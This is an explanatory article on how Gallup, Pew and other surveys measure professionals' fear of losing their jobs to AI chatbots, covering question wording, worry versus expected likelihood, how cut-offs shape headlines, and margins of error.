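# How surveys measure professionals' fear of losing their jobs to AI chatbots, and what they find

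## What a question about job threat asks

Surveys of perceived job threat measure whether workers believe or feel that they may lose their job to a technology. Pollsters and academic researchers have run many of them since November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Few mention chatbots by name. The usual terms are "AI", "generative AI" (software that produces text, images or code) or simply "technology", the word the American pollster Gallup has used in one of its questions since 2017. Some researchers survey a single profession, such as software developers. General polls cover all workers, and often their closest measure of professionals is a separate figure for college graduates.

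Results can differ widely even between surveys by the same polling organisation. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reported that 18% of US employees in a Gallup survey of February 2026 thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years. In September, Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reported that 27% of workers in Gallup's polling worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete. The two figures are some months apart, but the questions also differ in almost every part. Readers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap varies. In 2017 Gallup got 13% from both kinds of question.

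### Expecting a loss and worrying about it

Organisational psychologists were studying the fear of losing a job, which they call job insecurity, decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Job Insecurity and the Changing Workplace*, a review of the field by Lee, Huang and Ashford (2018), starts from Greenhalgh and Rosenblatt's 1984 definition of job insecurity as "perceived powerlessness to maintain desired continuity in a threatened job situation". The definition applies to people who still have the job, and it concerns that job, not their career or their chances elsewhere. Because it is about perception, two colleagues who face the same redundancy plan may report very different levels of insecurity. Gallup's questions cover the threat but not the powerlessness.

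Lee and colleagues separate two parts of job insecurity. Expected loss, which psychologists call cognitive job insecurity, is how likely a worker thinks job loss is. Worry, or affective job insecurity, is how much the prospect troubles them. The two usually go together, and Huang, Niu and colleagues model expected loss as a cause of worry in *Differentiating cognitive and affective job insecurity*. But a tenured professor may put the chance of dismissal at one in fifty and still worry about it. Lee and colleagues cite 2010 work by Klandermans and others, in which workers with insecure contracts thought job loss more likely but less severe than workers with secure contracts did.

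Jiang and Lavaysse (2018) pooled 535 independent samples and found that worrying about losing a job was more strongly related than expecting to lose it to most of the outcomes and correlates they examined. These are correlations, and some of them may reflect temperament, since an anxious person is apt to report both more worry and worse health. Still, researchers have reason to ask about worry if they want to know how AI affects workers' well-being, and about the likelihood of job loss if they want to know what workers expect.

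The public relations firm Edelman (2026) found that 77% of employees globally worry about losing their job, but only a quarter think a layoff within the next year is likely. The 77% measures worry and is not a forecast. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because Edelman tied the worry to a list of causes that included automation, offshoring and tariffs, and set the one-year limit only on the layoff.

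A worker can also keep a job but lose much of what made it worth having. Psychologists call doubt about keeping the job itself quantitative insecurity, and doubt about keeping its valued features qualitative insecurity. *Job Insecurity in the 21st Century* (2018), from Georgia Tech's Work Science Center, counts among these features the nature of the tasks, the methods of doing them and the culture of the organisation. Lee and colleagues add pay, location and opportunities for development. Qualitative insecurity may be the more pressing fear for professionals. A translator whose agency keeps her on to correct a chatbot's drafts, at a lower rate and with less standing among her clients, could truthfully tell a pollster that she doesn't expect to lose her job.

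In August 2023, Gallup (2023) asked employed adults about six possible setbacks. It found that 31% worried about a cut in benefits, 24% about a cut in wages, and 22% that technology would make their job obsolete. Only the question about obsolescence mentions technology, so the results don't show how many people worried about their benefits or wages because of it.

### The parts of an item

Survey researchers call a question together with its answer options an item. Here is an invented one:

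*How likely do you think it is that AI chatbots will cost you your job within the next five years: very likely, somewhat likely, not too likely or not at all likely?*

The question has a referent (whose job is at stake), a named technology, an event, a time horizon, a quality to judge (here likelihood) and a set of answer options. The table changes one part at a time. Each change could alter a person's answer even if their beliefs stayed the same.

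| Part changed | New wording | Who might now answer differently |
|---|---|---|
| Referent | "...will cost most people in your profession their jobs" | A senior lawyer who feels safe but expects firms to stop hiring juniors |
| Named technology | "...that technology will cost you your job" | A cashier who fears self-checkout machines and has no opinion of chatbots |
| Event | "...will lower your pay" | The translator with the corrected drafts |
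| Time horizon | "...within the next 20 years" | An accountant of 30 who thinks the next decade is safe |
| Thing judged | "How worried are you that...", with answers from "very worried" to "not at all worried" | An engineer of 63 who expects the loss and means to retire anyway |
| Answer options | "Yes" or "no" | Anyone who would have chosen "not too likely" and must now pick a side |

Pollsters vary all of these. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* draws on an item about whether AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The item covers the whole economy, so a respondent can expect fewer jobs overall while feeling secure in their own. Gallup's *American Workers' Views on the Likelihood of Losing Their Jobs* gives the wording of an item with a 12-month horizon and no named technology, so workers who expect to lose their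 jobs to a recession are counted with those who expect to lose them to a chatbot. Of Gallup's two questions on technology and jobs, the one about worry has the looser horizon ("in the near future") and the broader term ("technology").

The time horizon in a question can affect both how many workers expect to lose their jobs and which workers do. In spring 2017, Gallup randomly split a sample of workers and asked half about the next five years and half about the next 20. In the five-year group, 13% thought it very or somewhat likely that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their job, compared with 26% in the 20-year group. The longer period includes the shorter one, so a higher figure is expected, but the difference between education groups also changed. Over five years, 5% of college graduates expected to lose their jobs, compared with 16% of workers without a degree.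 Over 20 years, the two groups did not differ significantly. A report on professionals that used only the five-year question would therefore have found little worry among them.

Besides asking how likely job loss is or how much it worries people, surveys can ask how far respondents agree with a statement about it. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), a study on another subject that also measured attitudes to AI, had respondents rate the statement "Generative artificial intelligence will cause many job losses" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Someone who disagrees may expect no losses, or some but not many. Other researchers ask about impact, for instance whether AI will affect the respondent's career for better or for worse. A negative answer can mean anything from duller work to dismissal.

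Writers often mix up which of these a survey measured. Kemp cites the 18% as a sign that worker "concerns" have grown, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the 2025 results of a similar Gallup question under a heading about how few workers are "concerned". In both cases the workers had judged likelihood, which doesn't show how concerned they were.

Lee and colleagues consider measuring job insecurity with a single question, as ten of the 130 studies in their review did, inconsistent with current standards. This matters less for a pollster who wants one percentage for a whole country than for a psychologist who wants to rank individuals, because many of the random errors in individual answers cancel out in a large sample. But a single question about the likelihood of job loss doesn't measure worry, however many people answer it.

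### How merged answers make a headline

"Very likely" to "not at all likely" is a set of graded response options, answers in a fixed order with no fixed distance between them. News reports want one number, so the analyst chooses a cut-off, the point on the scale from which an answer counts as "sees a threat", and adds up everything on the far side of it. Suppose that a pollster asks 100 workers how likely they are to lose their job to AI, and the answers (invented) come out like this:

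| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 8% |
| Somewhat likely | 20% |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 26% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 27% |
| Very unlikely | 19% |

One editor adds the top three rows, gets 54%, and prints "Most workers think AI could take their job". Another adds the bottom three, gets 72%, and prints "Seven in ten workers do not expect to lose their job to AI". Both sums are correct, but both include the 26% in the middle, who said neither thing. Without them, 28% are on the likely side and 46% on the unlikely side, which supports neither headline.

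Real survey results allow the same choice of cut-off. In Gallup's 2017 question about the next 20 years, 8% of workers answered "very likely", 18% "somewhat likely", 27% "not too likely" and 45% "not at all likely". Gallup pointed out that the 26% in the top two groups is a substantial share of the workforce, and that almost half saw no likelihood at all. Adding the "not too likely" group to the top two gives 53%, a bare majority who allowed for at least some chance. The usual cut-off between "somewhat likely" and "not too likely" is a sensible convention, but others are possible.

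The midpoint is hard to interpret because people choose it for different reasons. On a scale that runs from a very negative to a very positive impact, the middle answer means that the respondent expects either no effect or a balance of good and bad effects. On an agree-disagree scale, it may mean mild doubt, indifference or no opinion. A "not sure" option separates out people with no opinion, but the analyst must then decide whether to count them in the percentages. If 24 of 100 workers call the loss likely, 56 call it unlikely and 20 are not sure, the share who see a threat is 24% of everyone and 30% of those who took a position. Pew's published percentage for AI and American jobs is a share of all adults, including those who were unsure.

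When a survey offers only two answers, "worried" and "not worried", the analyst has no answers to merge. Each respondent instead decides how much unease counts as worry, so a slightly uneasy worker may choose either answer.

### Who answers, and how precise the percentage is

A percentage from a few hundred people can describe a whole workforce if they are drawn at random from a known population, which makes them a probability sample. For its August 2023 poll, Gallup dialled random telephone numbers and reached 1,014 adults, of whom 491 had a job. It then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the population on traits such as age, sex, race and education, counting each member of an under-represented group as more than one person.

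The margin of error measures how much luck of the draw remains. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, at the customary 95% level, it is

$$\text{margin of error} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a pollster drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would give a share within this distance of the true one. For the 22% of Gallup's 491 workers who worried about obsolescence, *p* is 0.22, the square root is 0.0187, and the margin is 3.7 percentage points. So the share among all US workers was plausibly between about 18% and 26%. Gallup reports ±5 points for this sample because it gives the maximum margin, which occurs when *p* is one half, and because weighting reduces precision somewhat.

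The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees had a margin of ±0.9 points, according to the news site LatestLY. The formula for a simple random sample gives at most 0.6, and the difference implies that, after weighting, the survey was about as precise as a random sample of roughly 12,000 people. If the 2026 worry poll was about as large as the 2023 one, their margins combine to about five points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a nine-point gap.

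No such calculation works for a self-selected sample, in which people volunteered to take surveys, because the formula assumes that respondents were chosen at random. The researcher behind a July 2026 survey of American workers acknowledged in Fortune (2026) that the respondents had chosen to join YouGov's online panel and might therefore answer differently from workers picked at random. People who enjoy online surveys may well have more experience of AI than the average nurse or electrician, and weighting by age and education does not remove that difference. The survey also included no unemployed people. Any survey limited to people in work, random or not, leaves out those who are unemployed because a chatbot replaced them.

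For professionals, the size of the subgroup is often the tighter constraint. Gallup's 2023 sample of 491 workers included 239 college graduates, 20% of whom worried that technology would make their job obsolete. The margin of error on that 20% is about five points before adjusting for weighting, and the number of people in any single profession within the 239, such as lawyers, is too small to give a usable figure.

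## Own job or other people's: Pew's questions about chatbots

In June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew, a nonpartisan research organisation, surveys a standing panel of adults recruited by drawing home addresses at random. The share rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, which brought them level with people aged 30 to 64.

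Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the other answers. Of the 3,488 respondents, 5% expected more jobs, 10% thought AI would not make much difference, and 14% were not sure. The sample included retired people and others without a job.

Pew's published results on workers' own jobs are older. It asked workers in July 2023 how much chatbots would affect their jobs, and in October 2024 what AI would do to their job opportunities. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 178* (2025) has September 2025 results for some of the same questions, but none on workers' feelings or prospects. The share of workers who did at least some of their work with AI grew from 16% in October 2024 to 21% in September 2025, so the figures below describe a workforce that used AI less than today's does.

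### The 2023 question about chatbots

Pew's July 2023 survey is one of the few that mention chatbots by name. Pew surveyed 5,057 adults less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and asked its questions about jobs only of the 3,813 who had heard at least a little about the program. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 131 Internet Topline* (2023) gives the wording. Pew asked the 2,485 of them who were working for pay how much of an impact "chatbots like ChatGPT" would have "on your own job" in the next 20 years, with the options of a major impact, a minor impact, no impact or "not sure". It asked all 3,813 the same question about five other occupations, listed in random order.

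| Job | Major impact | Minor impact | No impact | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 56% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| Graphic designers | 54% | 21% | 4% | 21% |
| Journalists | 52% | 24% | 4% | 20% |
| Teachers | 44% | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Lawyers | 31% | 33% | 10% | 26% |
| Respondent's own job | 19% | 36% | 27% | 19% |

Pew's headline was that few Americans thought chatbots would have a major impact on their job, but 55% of those who answered the same question expected at least some impact.

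Pew's percentages leave out the adults who had not heard of ChatGPT, about a quarter of the total. If workers had heard of it at the same rate as adults in general, the 19% who expected a major impact were about 14% of all workers.

Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* (2023) breaks the own-job answers down by industry and education. Information and technology workers were the most likely to expect an impact, with 75% expecting a major or minor one. The share expecting a major impact was 37%, about twice the figure for all workers. About two-thirds of workers in education expected some impact, as did about two-thirds in banking, finance, accounting, real estate or insurance. The share was 40% in a group that combined hospitality and service with arts, entertainment and recreation. This group is of little use for studying professionals because it puts musicians and illustrators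 together with waiters and hotel cleaners.

The differences by education were almost as large. Among workers with a postgraduate degree, 71% expected some impact, compared with 60% of those with only a bachelor's degree, 48% of those with some college and 42% of those with a high school diploma or less. So in 2023, professionals were more likely than other workers to expect chatbots to affect their jobs.

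### Why impact is not threat

Pew's answer options don't distinguish good impacts from bad ones. A freelance programmer who expects a chatbot to double what she can deliver and bill for would truthfully answer "major impact", and so would a copywriter who expects it to take most of his clients. Pew also asked the same workers how helpful chatbots would be for their work, and 15% said extremely or very helpful. The published results don't show how many of that 15% were also among the 19% who expected a major impact.

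Pew surveyed 11,004 adults earlier, in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023, *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*). It asked how large an impact AI would have in the workplace over the next 20 years, then whether AI would help or hurt more. It asked about both workers generally and "you, personally".

| Answer | Workers generally | You, personally |
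|---|---|---|
| Major impact | 62% | 28% |
| Will help more than it hurts | 13% | 16% |
| Will equally help and hurt | 32% | 30% |
| Will hurt more than it helps | 32% | 15% |
| Not sure whether it will help or hurt | 22% | 38% |

On the personal question, 28% of adults expected a major impact and 15% expected to be hurt more than helped. So at least 13% of adults (28 minus 15), almost half of the 28%, expected a major impact without expecting net harm. For workers generally, the same subtraction leaves at least 30 of the 62 percentage points. A journalist who reported the "major impact" figures as the share of people who felt threatened could therefore overstate that share by a factor of nearly two, and possibly by more.

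The word "impact" also covers effects other than losing work. Before asking, Pew told respondents that employers were using AI in hiring, in evaluating workers and "even to do jobs humans used to do". Someone who imagined a program rejecting their next application could answer "major impact" without thinking about automation.

### The 2024 survey of workers

In October 2024 Pew surveyed only workers, and this time it asked how they felt about AI in the workplace and whether it would lead to more or fewer job opportunities. Lin and Parker (2025), in *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*, analysed the answers of 5,273 employed adults. The questionnaire is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 157 Social and Demographic Trends* (2024). Pew first asked how much respondents had heard about AI in the workplace, and did not ask the 17% who had heard nothing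 about their feelings or job opportunities.

The rest considered "how AI may be used in the workplace in the future" and said whether they generally felt hopeful, excited, worried or overwhelmed. Each feeling was a separate yes-or-no question, in random order, so a person could say yes to all four. Among all workers, 52% felt worried, 36% hopeful, 33% overwhelmed and 29% excited. These add up to 150%, so many workers must have reported more than one feeling.

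The 52% measures worry about AI in workplaces, not about the respondent's own job. Daily Herald's *American workers are skeptical AI will help them on the job* (2025) pointed out that Pew did not ask why people felt as they did. Losing work is one possible reason, and surveillance is another. In Pew's December 2022 survey, 81% of adults said workers would definitely or probably feel inappropriately watched if employers used AI to analyse how they did their jobs.

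The other question came closer to measuring job threat. It asked whether, in the long run, the use of AI in the workplace would lead to more job opportunities "for you", fewer, or not much difference, with "not sure" as a fourth option. Because it asked about respondents' own prospects, a hopeful programmer and a fearful copywriter could give different answers. Overall, 32% of workers expected fewer opportunities, 6% more and 31% not much difference, while 13% were not sure. "Fewer opportunities" is still broader than losing a job, since a lecturer with a permanent post may expect universities to advertise fewer posts and feel safe in her own.

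In 2023 Pew excluded people who had never heard of ChatGPT from its percentages. In 2024 it included the 17% who had heard nothing about AI at work, so they count as not worried and as not expecting fewer opportunities. This is reasonable for describing the whole workforce, but it distorts comparisons between groups, because workers with less education were much less likely to have heard of AI at work. Dividing each published figure by the share of the group that Pew asked removes this distortion.

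| Group | Expected fewer opportunities, as published | Had not heard of AI at work | Expected fewer opportunities, of those asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some college or less | 33% | 23% | 43% |
| Bachelor's degree only | 35% | 10% | 39% |
| Postgraduate degree | 24% | 6% | 26% |
| AI users | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| Other workers | 30% | 21% | 38% |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated from rounded figures. In the published column, workers with a bachelor's degree are slightly more pessimistic than the other two education groups. Among those who answered, pessimism falls steadily as education rises, and postgraduates are much less pessimistic than the other groups. Among all postgraduates, 48% thought AI would make little difference to their opportunities. Pessimism also falls as income rises. Lin and Parker found that 37% of lower-income workers expected fewer opportunities,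 compared with 26% of upper-income workers, even though more of the lower-income group had never heard of AI at work.

The correction also changes the results on feelings. Lin and Parker reported that 57% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree were worried, compared with 48% of workers with less education. Among the workers Pew asked, the share was 63% in both groups, though graduates were more often hopeful (48%, compared with 39% of others) and excited (42%, compared with 30%). Graduates therefore appeared more worried because more of them had heard of AI at work. If Pew had asked workers who had heard nothing, they might have answered differently from those who had.

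Postgraduates' answers are the clearest evidence that expecting AI to affect your job is different from feeling threatened by it. In 2023 they were the education group most likely to expect chatbots to affect their jobs, and in 2024 they were the least likely to expect fewer opportunities. The surveys were 15 months apart, one asked about chatbots and the other about AI in the workplace, and not all the same people took part. Still, it seems more likely that many highly educated workers expect AI to change their work without harming them than that the group changed its mind so much between surveys.

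Lin and Parker also compared AI users, the 16% of workers who did at least some of their work with AI, with other workers. Of the users, 42% expected fewer opportunities and 15% expected more, compared with 30% and 5% of other workers. Among those who answered, the difference in pessimism shrinks from 12 points to about four, which chance could explain in a group of roughly 850 users, but users were still more optimistic, at 15% against about 6%. AI users thus had firmer expectations and were more often hopeful, but this doesn't show that using AI made them hopeful. They were younger and better educated than other workers, and more of them worked in information and technology, where 16% expected more opportunities whether they used AI or not.

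### The gap between own job and other people's

Pew asked two very similar questions in 2024. In August, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country. In October, 32% of workers, or 39% of those who got the question, expected it to lead to fewer opportunities for themselves. The answer options were almost the same, so the difference must come mainly from whose jobs the question was about, although the October question also had a vaguer time horizon and went only to workers.

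The gap between expecting job losses in general and expecting to lose one's own job is wider still in Gallup's polling. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a Gallup poll with Bentley University, reported that 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The share expecting job losses rose 13 points among adults under 30, to 75%, and nine points among those aged 45 to 59, to 84%. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, only 6% expected an increase in jobs. In a separate Gallup survey in February, 18% of employees thought they were likely to lose their job to AI or automation within five years.

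Gallup's figure is higher than Pew's, at 79% compared with 71%, even though it covers ten years and Pew's covers 20. Pew's "not sure" option may explain part of the difference. Without the people who chose it or gave no answer, Pew's figure would be 83%.

Much of the gap between what people expect for the country's jobs and for their own needs no psychological explanation. Suppose a country has 100 jobs, AI will eliminate ten of them, and every worker knows this. All 100 would correctly say that there will be fewer jobs. If the ten who will lose their jobs know who they are, 10% would say they expect to lose their own. If nobody knows, each worker faces a one-in-ten chance, and all 100 might reasonably answer that losing their own job is "not too likely". A poll would then find that 100% expected job losses and 0% expected to lose their own job, and nobody would have made a mistake. For the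 same reason, 79% and 18% can both be sensible answers from the same public.

In the 2023 survey, Pew compared the respondent's own job with particular occupations rather than a national total, and much of the gap comes from the choice of occupations. All five involve a lot of writing, drawing or coding, which ChatGPT and similar programs were already doing in 2023. The workers who judged their own jobs included cooks, drivers and nurses, so the average job in that group was less exposed.

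A fairer comparison is between outsiders' views of a line of work and the views of the people in it. Pew found that 56% of adults who had heard of ChatGPT expected a major impact on software engineers, while 37% of information and technology workers expected one on their own jobs. The match is rough because the industry also employs sales staff, network technicians and help desk workers, whose jobs may be less exposed. They could account for some of the 19-point gap. The rest could be because insiders knew their work better or were too optimistic about it.

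People were only slightly surer about their own jobs than about other people's, with 19% not sure about their own job, compared with 20% to 26% for the five occupations. This gives little support to the idea that better knowledge was the main reason. In December 2022, more people were unsure whether AI would help or hurt them personally (38%) than whether it would help or hurt workers generally (22%). This is understandable, since a paralegal knows which of her tasks a chatbot could do, but not whether her firm will respond by dismissing her, cutting her hours or taking on more cases. Still, workers' answers about their own jobs were not guesswork. They varied between industries in a plausible direction, from 40% expecting some impact in hospitality and the arts to 75% in information and technology.

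The remaining possible explanation is unrealistic optimism, the general tendency to think that misfortune is likelier to strike other people. If it explains the gap, fewer people should expect harm for themselves than for others, and more should expect a benefit. The December 2022 answers clearly fit only the first prediction. The share expecting more harm than help fell from 32% for workers generally to 15% for the respondents themselves, but the share expecting more help than harm rose only from 13% to 16%. Most of the difference went into "not sure". The comparison is also weakened because about 40% of the respondents were not working, half of them retired, so many had no job for AI to help or hurt.

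Answers to a newer Pew question fit optimism better. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) reports answers from February 2026 about whether AI's impact over 20 years will be positive or negative. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 40% expected a negative impact on society and 31% a negative impact on themselves, while 16% expected a positive impact on society and 23% a positive impact on themselves. People thus expected less harm and more benefit for themselves than for society. But the question covered all of life, not only work, and a person can believe that AI will damage schools or elections without expecting much harm to their own life.

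Pew's surveys therefore don't show that workers are too optimistic about their own jobs. Optimism may well contribute to the gap, but most of the gap can arise without it. A researcher could test for optimism by asking a random sample of software engineers how likely they are to lose their own job to AI within ten years, and how likely a typical software engineer is to do so. Because the sample represents the profession, the two averages should be close. If the average for their own jobs were much lower, the engineers as a group would be underestimating their own risk or overestimating everyone else's.

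## Worried or not, likely or not: two Gallup questions

Pew's latest results on workers' own jobs date from October 2024. Gallup has newer ones, from two questions it asks only of workers about their own jobs. In a telephone poll each August, interviewers ask workers whether they are worried that technology will make their job obsolete. In a much larger survey of employees, Gallup asks how likely they think it is that technology will eliminate their job within five years.

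### The telephone question

Gallup asks employed adults whether they are "worried or not worried" about six things happening "to you, personally, in the near future", including "that your job will become obsolete because of technology". In the 2023 poll, workers first heard four items about benefits, wages, hours and layoffs, in random order, and then one about technology and one about jobs moving overseas. Hearing about layoffs and pay cuts just before the technology question may have influenced their answers. Gallup also does not define the "near future", so one worker may think of next spring and another of the next decade.

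Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the share of workers who were worried stayed fairly flat, at 13% in 2017, 15% in 2018, 17% in 2019 and 15% in 2021. It was 22% in August 2023 and 20% in 2025, then reached 27% in August 2026, the highest since Gallup began asking. The wording has changed once, after 2017, when interviewers said "obsolete or unnecessary". That phrase is slightly broader, so the change can't explain why later figures are higher.

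Part of the 27% probably has little to do with chatbots, since 13% to 17% of workers were already worried before ChatGPT existed.

Lydia Saad, who directs Gallup's US social research, told Marketplace (2023) that the rise in worry between 2021 and 2023 happened "almost exclusively" among college graduates. According to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, the share of graduates who were worried rose from 8% to 20%, while the share among workers without a degree barely changed, ending at 24%. The 12-point rise is well outside sampling error if Gallup interviewed about as many graduates in 2021 as in 2023. Before then, workers without degrees had always been the more worried group.

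Of the six worries, only the one about technology rose by a statistically significant amount between 2021 and 2023, so a general fear about the economy doesn't explain the rise. In the last deep recession, by contrast, the share of workers worried about being laid off doubled, from 15% in August 2008 to 31% a year later. A new fear specific to office work fits the 2023 results better, and ChatGPT is the obvious candidate for its cause, though Gallup did not ask workers which technology they had in mind.

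Graduates were still not unusually worried in 2023. They had only caught up with everyone else.

| Group, August 2023 | Workers interviewed | Worried about technology | Margin of error before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 133 | 28% | ±8 |
| Aged 35 to 54 | 218 | 23% | ±6 |
| Aged 55 and over | 132 | 14% | ±6 |
| High school or less | 78 | 32% | ±10 |
| Some college | 167 | 16% | ±6 |
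| College graduate | 239 | 20% | ±5 |
| Household income under $50,000 | 80 | 36% | ±11 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 142 | 21% | ±7 |
| $100,000 or more | 242 | 17% | ±5 |

The 24% for workers without a degree is an average of those with some college (16%) and those with a high school education or less (32%), and graduates fell between these two groups. Workers in the highest-income households, which probably include most lawyers and engineers, were about half as likely to be worried as those in the lowest-income households. Younger workers were more worried than older ones, and their worry had grown. HR Dive reported that in 2021, 17% of workers aged 18 to 34 were worried, the same share as among those aged 35 to 54.

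By August 2026, graduates had become slightly more likely to worry than other workers. Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malay-language report on the poll, put worry at 29% among graduates and 25% among other workers. With perhaps 250 people in each group, the four-point gap could easily be chance, but the rise among graduates from 8% in 2021 is far too large to be. For 2017, Astro Awani lists 15% and 10% in an order that implies graduates were more worried then too. This is probably a mistake, because it contradicts Saad's account. Graduates at 10% and others at 15% would also average to the 13% that Gallup published, if graduates made up about 40% of workers, as they did in 2023.

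Age divided workers more than education did. Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a short Chinese-language report, says that 34% of workers under 45 worried that technology would make their job obsolete, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over. Overall, 27% had this worry, slightly more than the 24% who feared being laid off at all, while 33% feared a cut in benefits. Workers can worry that their job will become obsolete without fearing a layoff. A payroll clerk may expect software to take over her job and her employer to find her another one, and a worker close to retirement may expect to leave before the layoffs come.

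### Is a seven-point rise in one year real?

Saad reported the increase from 20% in 2025 to 27% in 2026 as a rise of seven percentage points. Each figure comes from only about 500 workers, and the change between them carries the sampling error of both. Gallup interviewed 507 employed adults in August 2026. Assuming 500 in 2025, the margin of error on the difference for simple random samples is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{500} + \frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{507}} \approx 5.2 \text{ points}$$

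The 7-point rise exceeds the 5.2-point margin, so it is statistically significant by this test, but the test ignores the precision lost in weighting. Gallup gives a maximum margin of ±6 points for its 507 workers, about 1.4 times the ±4.4 or so for a simple random sample of that size. Widening the margin on the difference by the same factor gives 7.2 points. If the 2025 poll was as precise as the 2023 one, for which Gallup gave ±5, the margin falls to about 6.7.

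The seven-point rise is borderline statistically significant. If worry had not changed, two polls like these would still differ by seven points or more about once in 20 tries. Worry probably grew, but the true increase could be anything from almost nothing to about 14 points. The longer trend is much more certain, because the 14-point rise since 2017 is twice its margin of error.

By 2026, Gallup was also weighting its sample to match the country's mix of party supporters, which it did not do in 2023. This probably made little difference, since 21% of Republicans, 24% of independents and 21% of Democrats were worried in 2023. It could matter more if worry has split along party lines since then.

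### The panel question

Each quarter, Gallup surveys employed members of the Gallup Panel, a standing group drawn at random from the population. Gallup has asked them how likely it is that "new technology, automation, robots or AI" will eliminate their current job within the next five years. According to *‘I don’t need help’*, an Associated Press story (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), 15% called this very or somewhat likely in 2025, and 18% did in February 2026.

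The three-point rise is smaller than the seven-point rise but better established. The February survey's margin of error was only ±0.9 points, and if the 2025 survey was about as precise, the margin of error on the change is about ±1.3 points.

Most of the 18% called job loss only somewhat likely. In *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*, Makridis (2026) analysed four waves of the panel from 2023 to early 2026 and found that only about 3% to 4% of workers thought they were very likely to lose their jobs. The share who called it very or somewhat likely ranged from 14% to 19%. His figure for early 2026 is 19%, one point above Gallup's published figure, perhaps because he kept a slightly different set of respondents.

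Among employees whose organisation had adopted AI, the February figure was 23%. Kemp reported that 41% of employees worked for such an organisation, so the figure for everyone else must have been about 14% or 15% to give 18% overall. A gap of eight or nine points is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but its cause is less clear. Employers that have adopted AI appear to change their staffing more. Their employees were more likely than others to say that the organisation was cutting jobs (23%, compared with 16%) and that it was hiring (34%, compared with 28%). The gap in reported cuts was wider in organisations with 10,000 or more employees (33%, compared with 23%). Employees who have seen colleagues leave may expect to lose their own jobs too, whatever the reason for the cuts.

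### The two questions side by side

| | Telephone poll | Workforce panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | About 500 employed adults, a new sample each August | More than 20,000 employees in February 2026, from a standing panel |
| How | Interview by telephone | Questionnaire, usually online |
| Cause named | "Technology" | New technology, automation, robots or AI |
| What happens to the job | Becomes obsolete | Disappears |
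| Time horizon | "In the near future" | Five years |
| What workers judge | Whether they are worried | How likely it is |
| Answers | Worried, not worried | Graded, with "very likely" and "somewhat likely" at the top |
| Latest result | 27% (August 2026) | 18% (February 2026) |
| Margin of error | ±6 at most | ±0.9 |

The telephone figure is nine points higher than the panel figure, even though some of these differences should have the opposite effect. Five years is at least as long as most people's idea of the near future, and a list that includes robots and AI may bring to mind threats that the word "technology" does not. Some people may also be less willing to admit to a stranger on the telephone that they are worried.

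Timing accounts for only a little of this gap. If the panel figure kept rising at three points a year, it would have been about 20% by August, leaving a gap of about seven points. Most of the rest must come from the difference between worry and likelihood, the number of answers offered, or who takes part. The two Gallup surveys differ in all three ways, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

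Who is surveyed may matter more for professionals than for other workers. The panel results cover people who work for organisations, while the telephone poll covers anyone employed full-time or part-time. If the panel figures exclude freelancers, they leave out many translators, illustrators and copywriters, whose clients can replace them with a chatbot without laying anyone off.

In a March 2026 Fox News poll, about seven in ten employed voters were "not very" or "not at all" concerned that AI could eliminate their current job, according to O'Brien and Sanders. At most about three in ten were therefore concerned, which is close to Gallup's telephone figure, although Fox News named only AI and offered a graded scale. This suggests that the gap between Gallup's two figures has more to do with asking about worry than with offering only two answers. But the Fox News poll sampled registered voters,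 and one poll is weak evidence.

Since 2017, when both figures stood at 13%, worry has risen by 14 points and expected loss by five. One reason may be that the 18% leaves out workers who say losing their job is "not too likely" or "not at all likely". A radiographer who has moved from "not at all likely" in 2017 to "not too likely" now doesn't add to that figure, but if she is now uneasy enough to say "worried", she does add to the one in the telephone poll. Small shifts like this across many workers could double the share who are worried while adding only a few points to the share who expect to lose their job.

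### AI use, managers and fear

Makridis, a researcher at Gallup, reports in its article *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that frequent users of AI fear it more than less frequent users do. In most of the four waves, workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to say they were very likely to lose their job. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points.

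Scott Segal, a social worker in Virginia and a frequent AI user, told O'Brien and Sanders that he uses it to find health services for elderly patients and believes it could soon replace him. He has been asking chatbots how to save for retirement.

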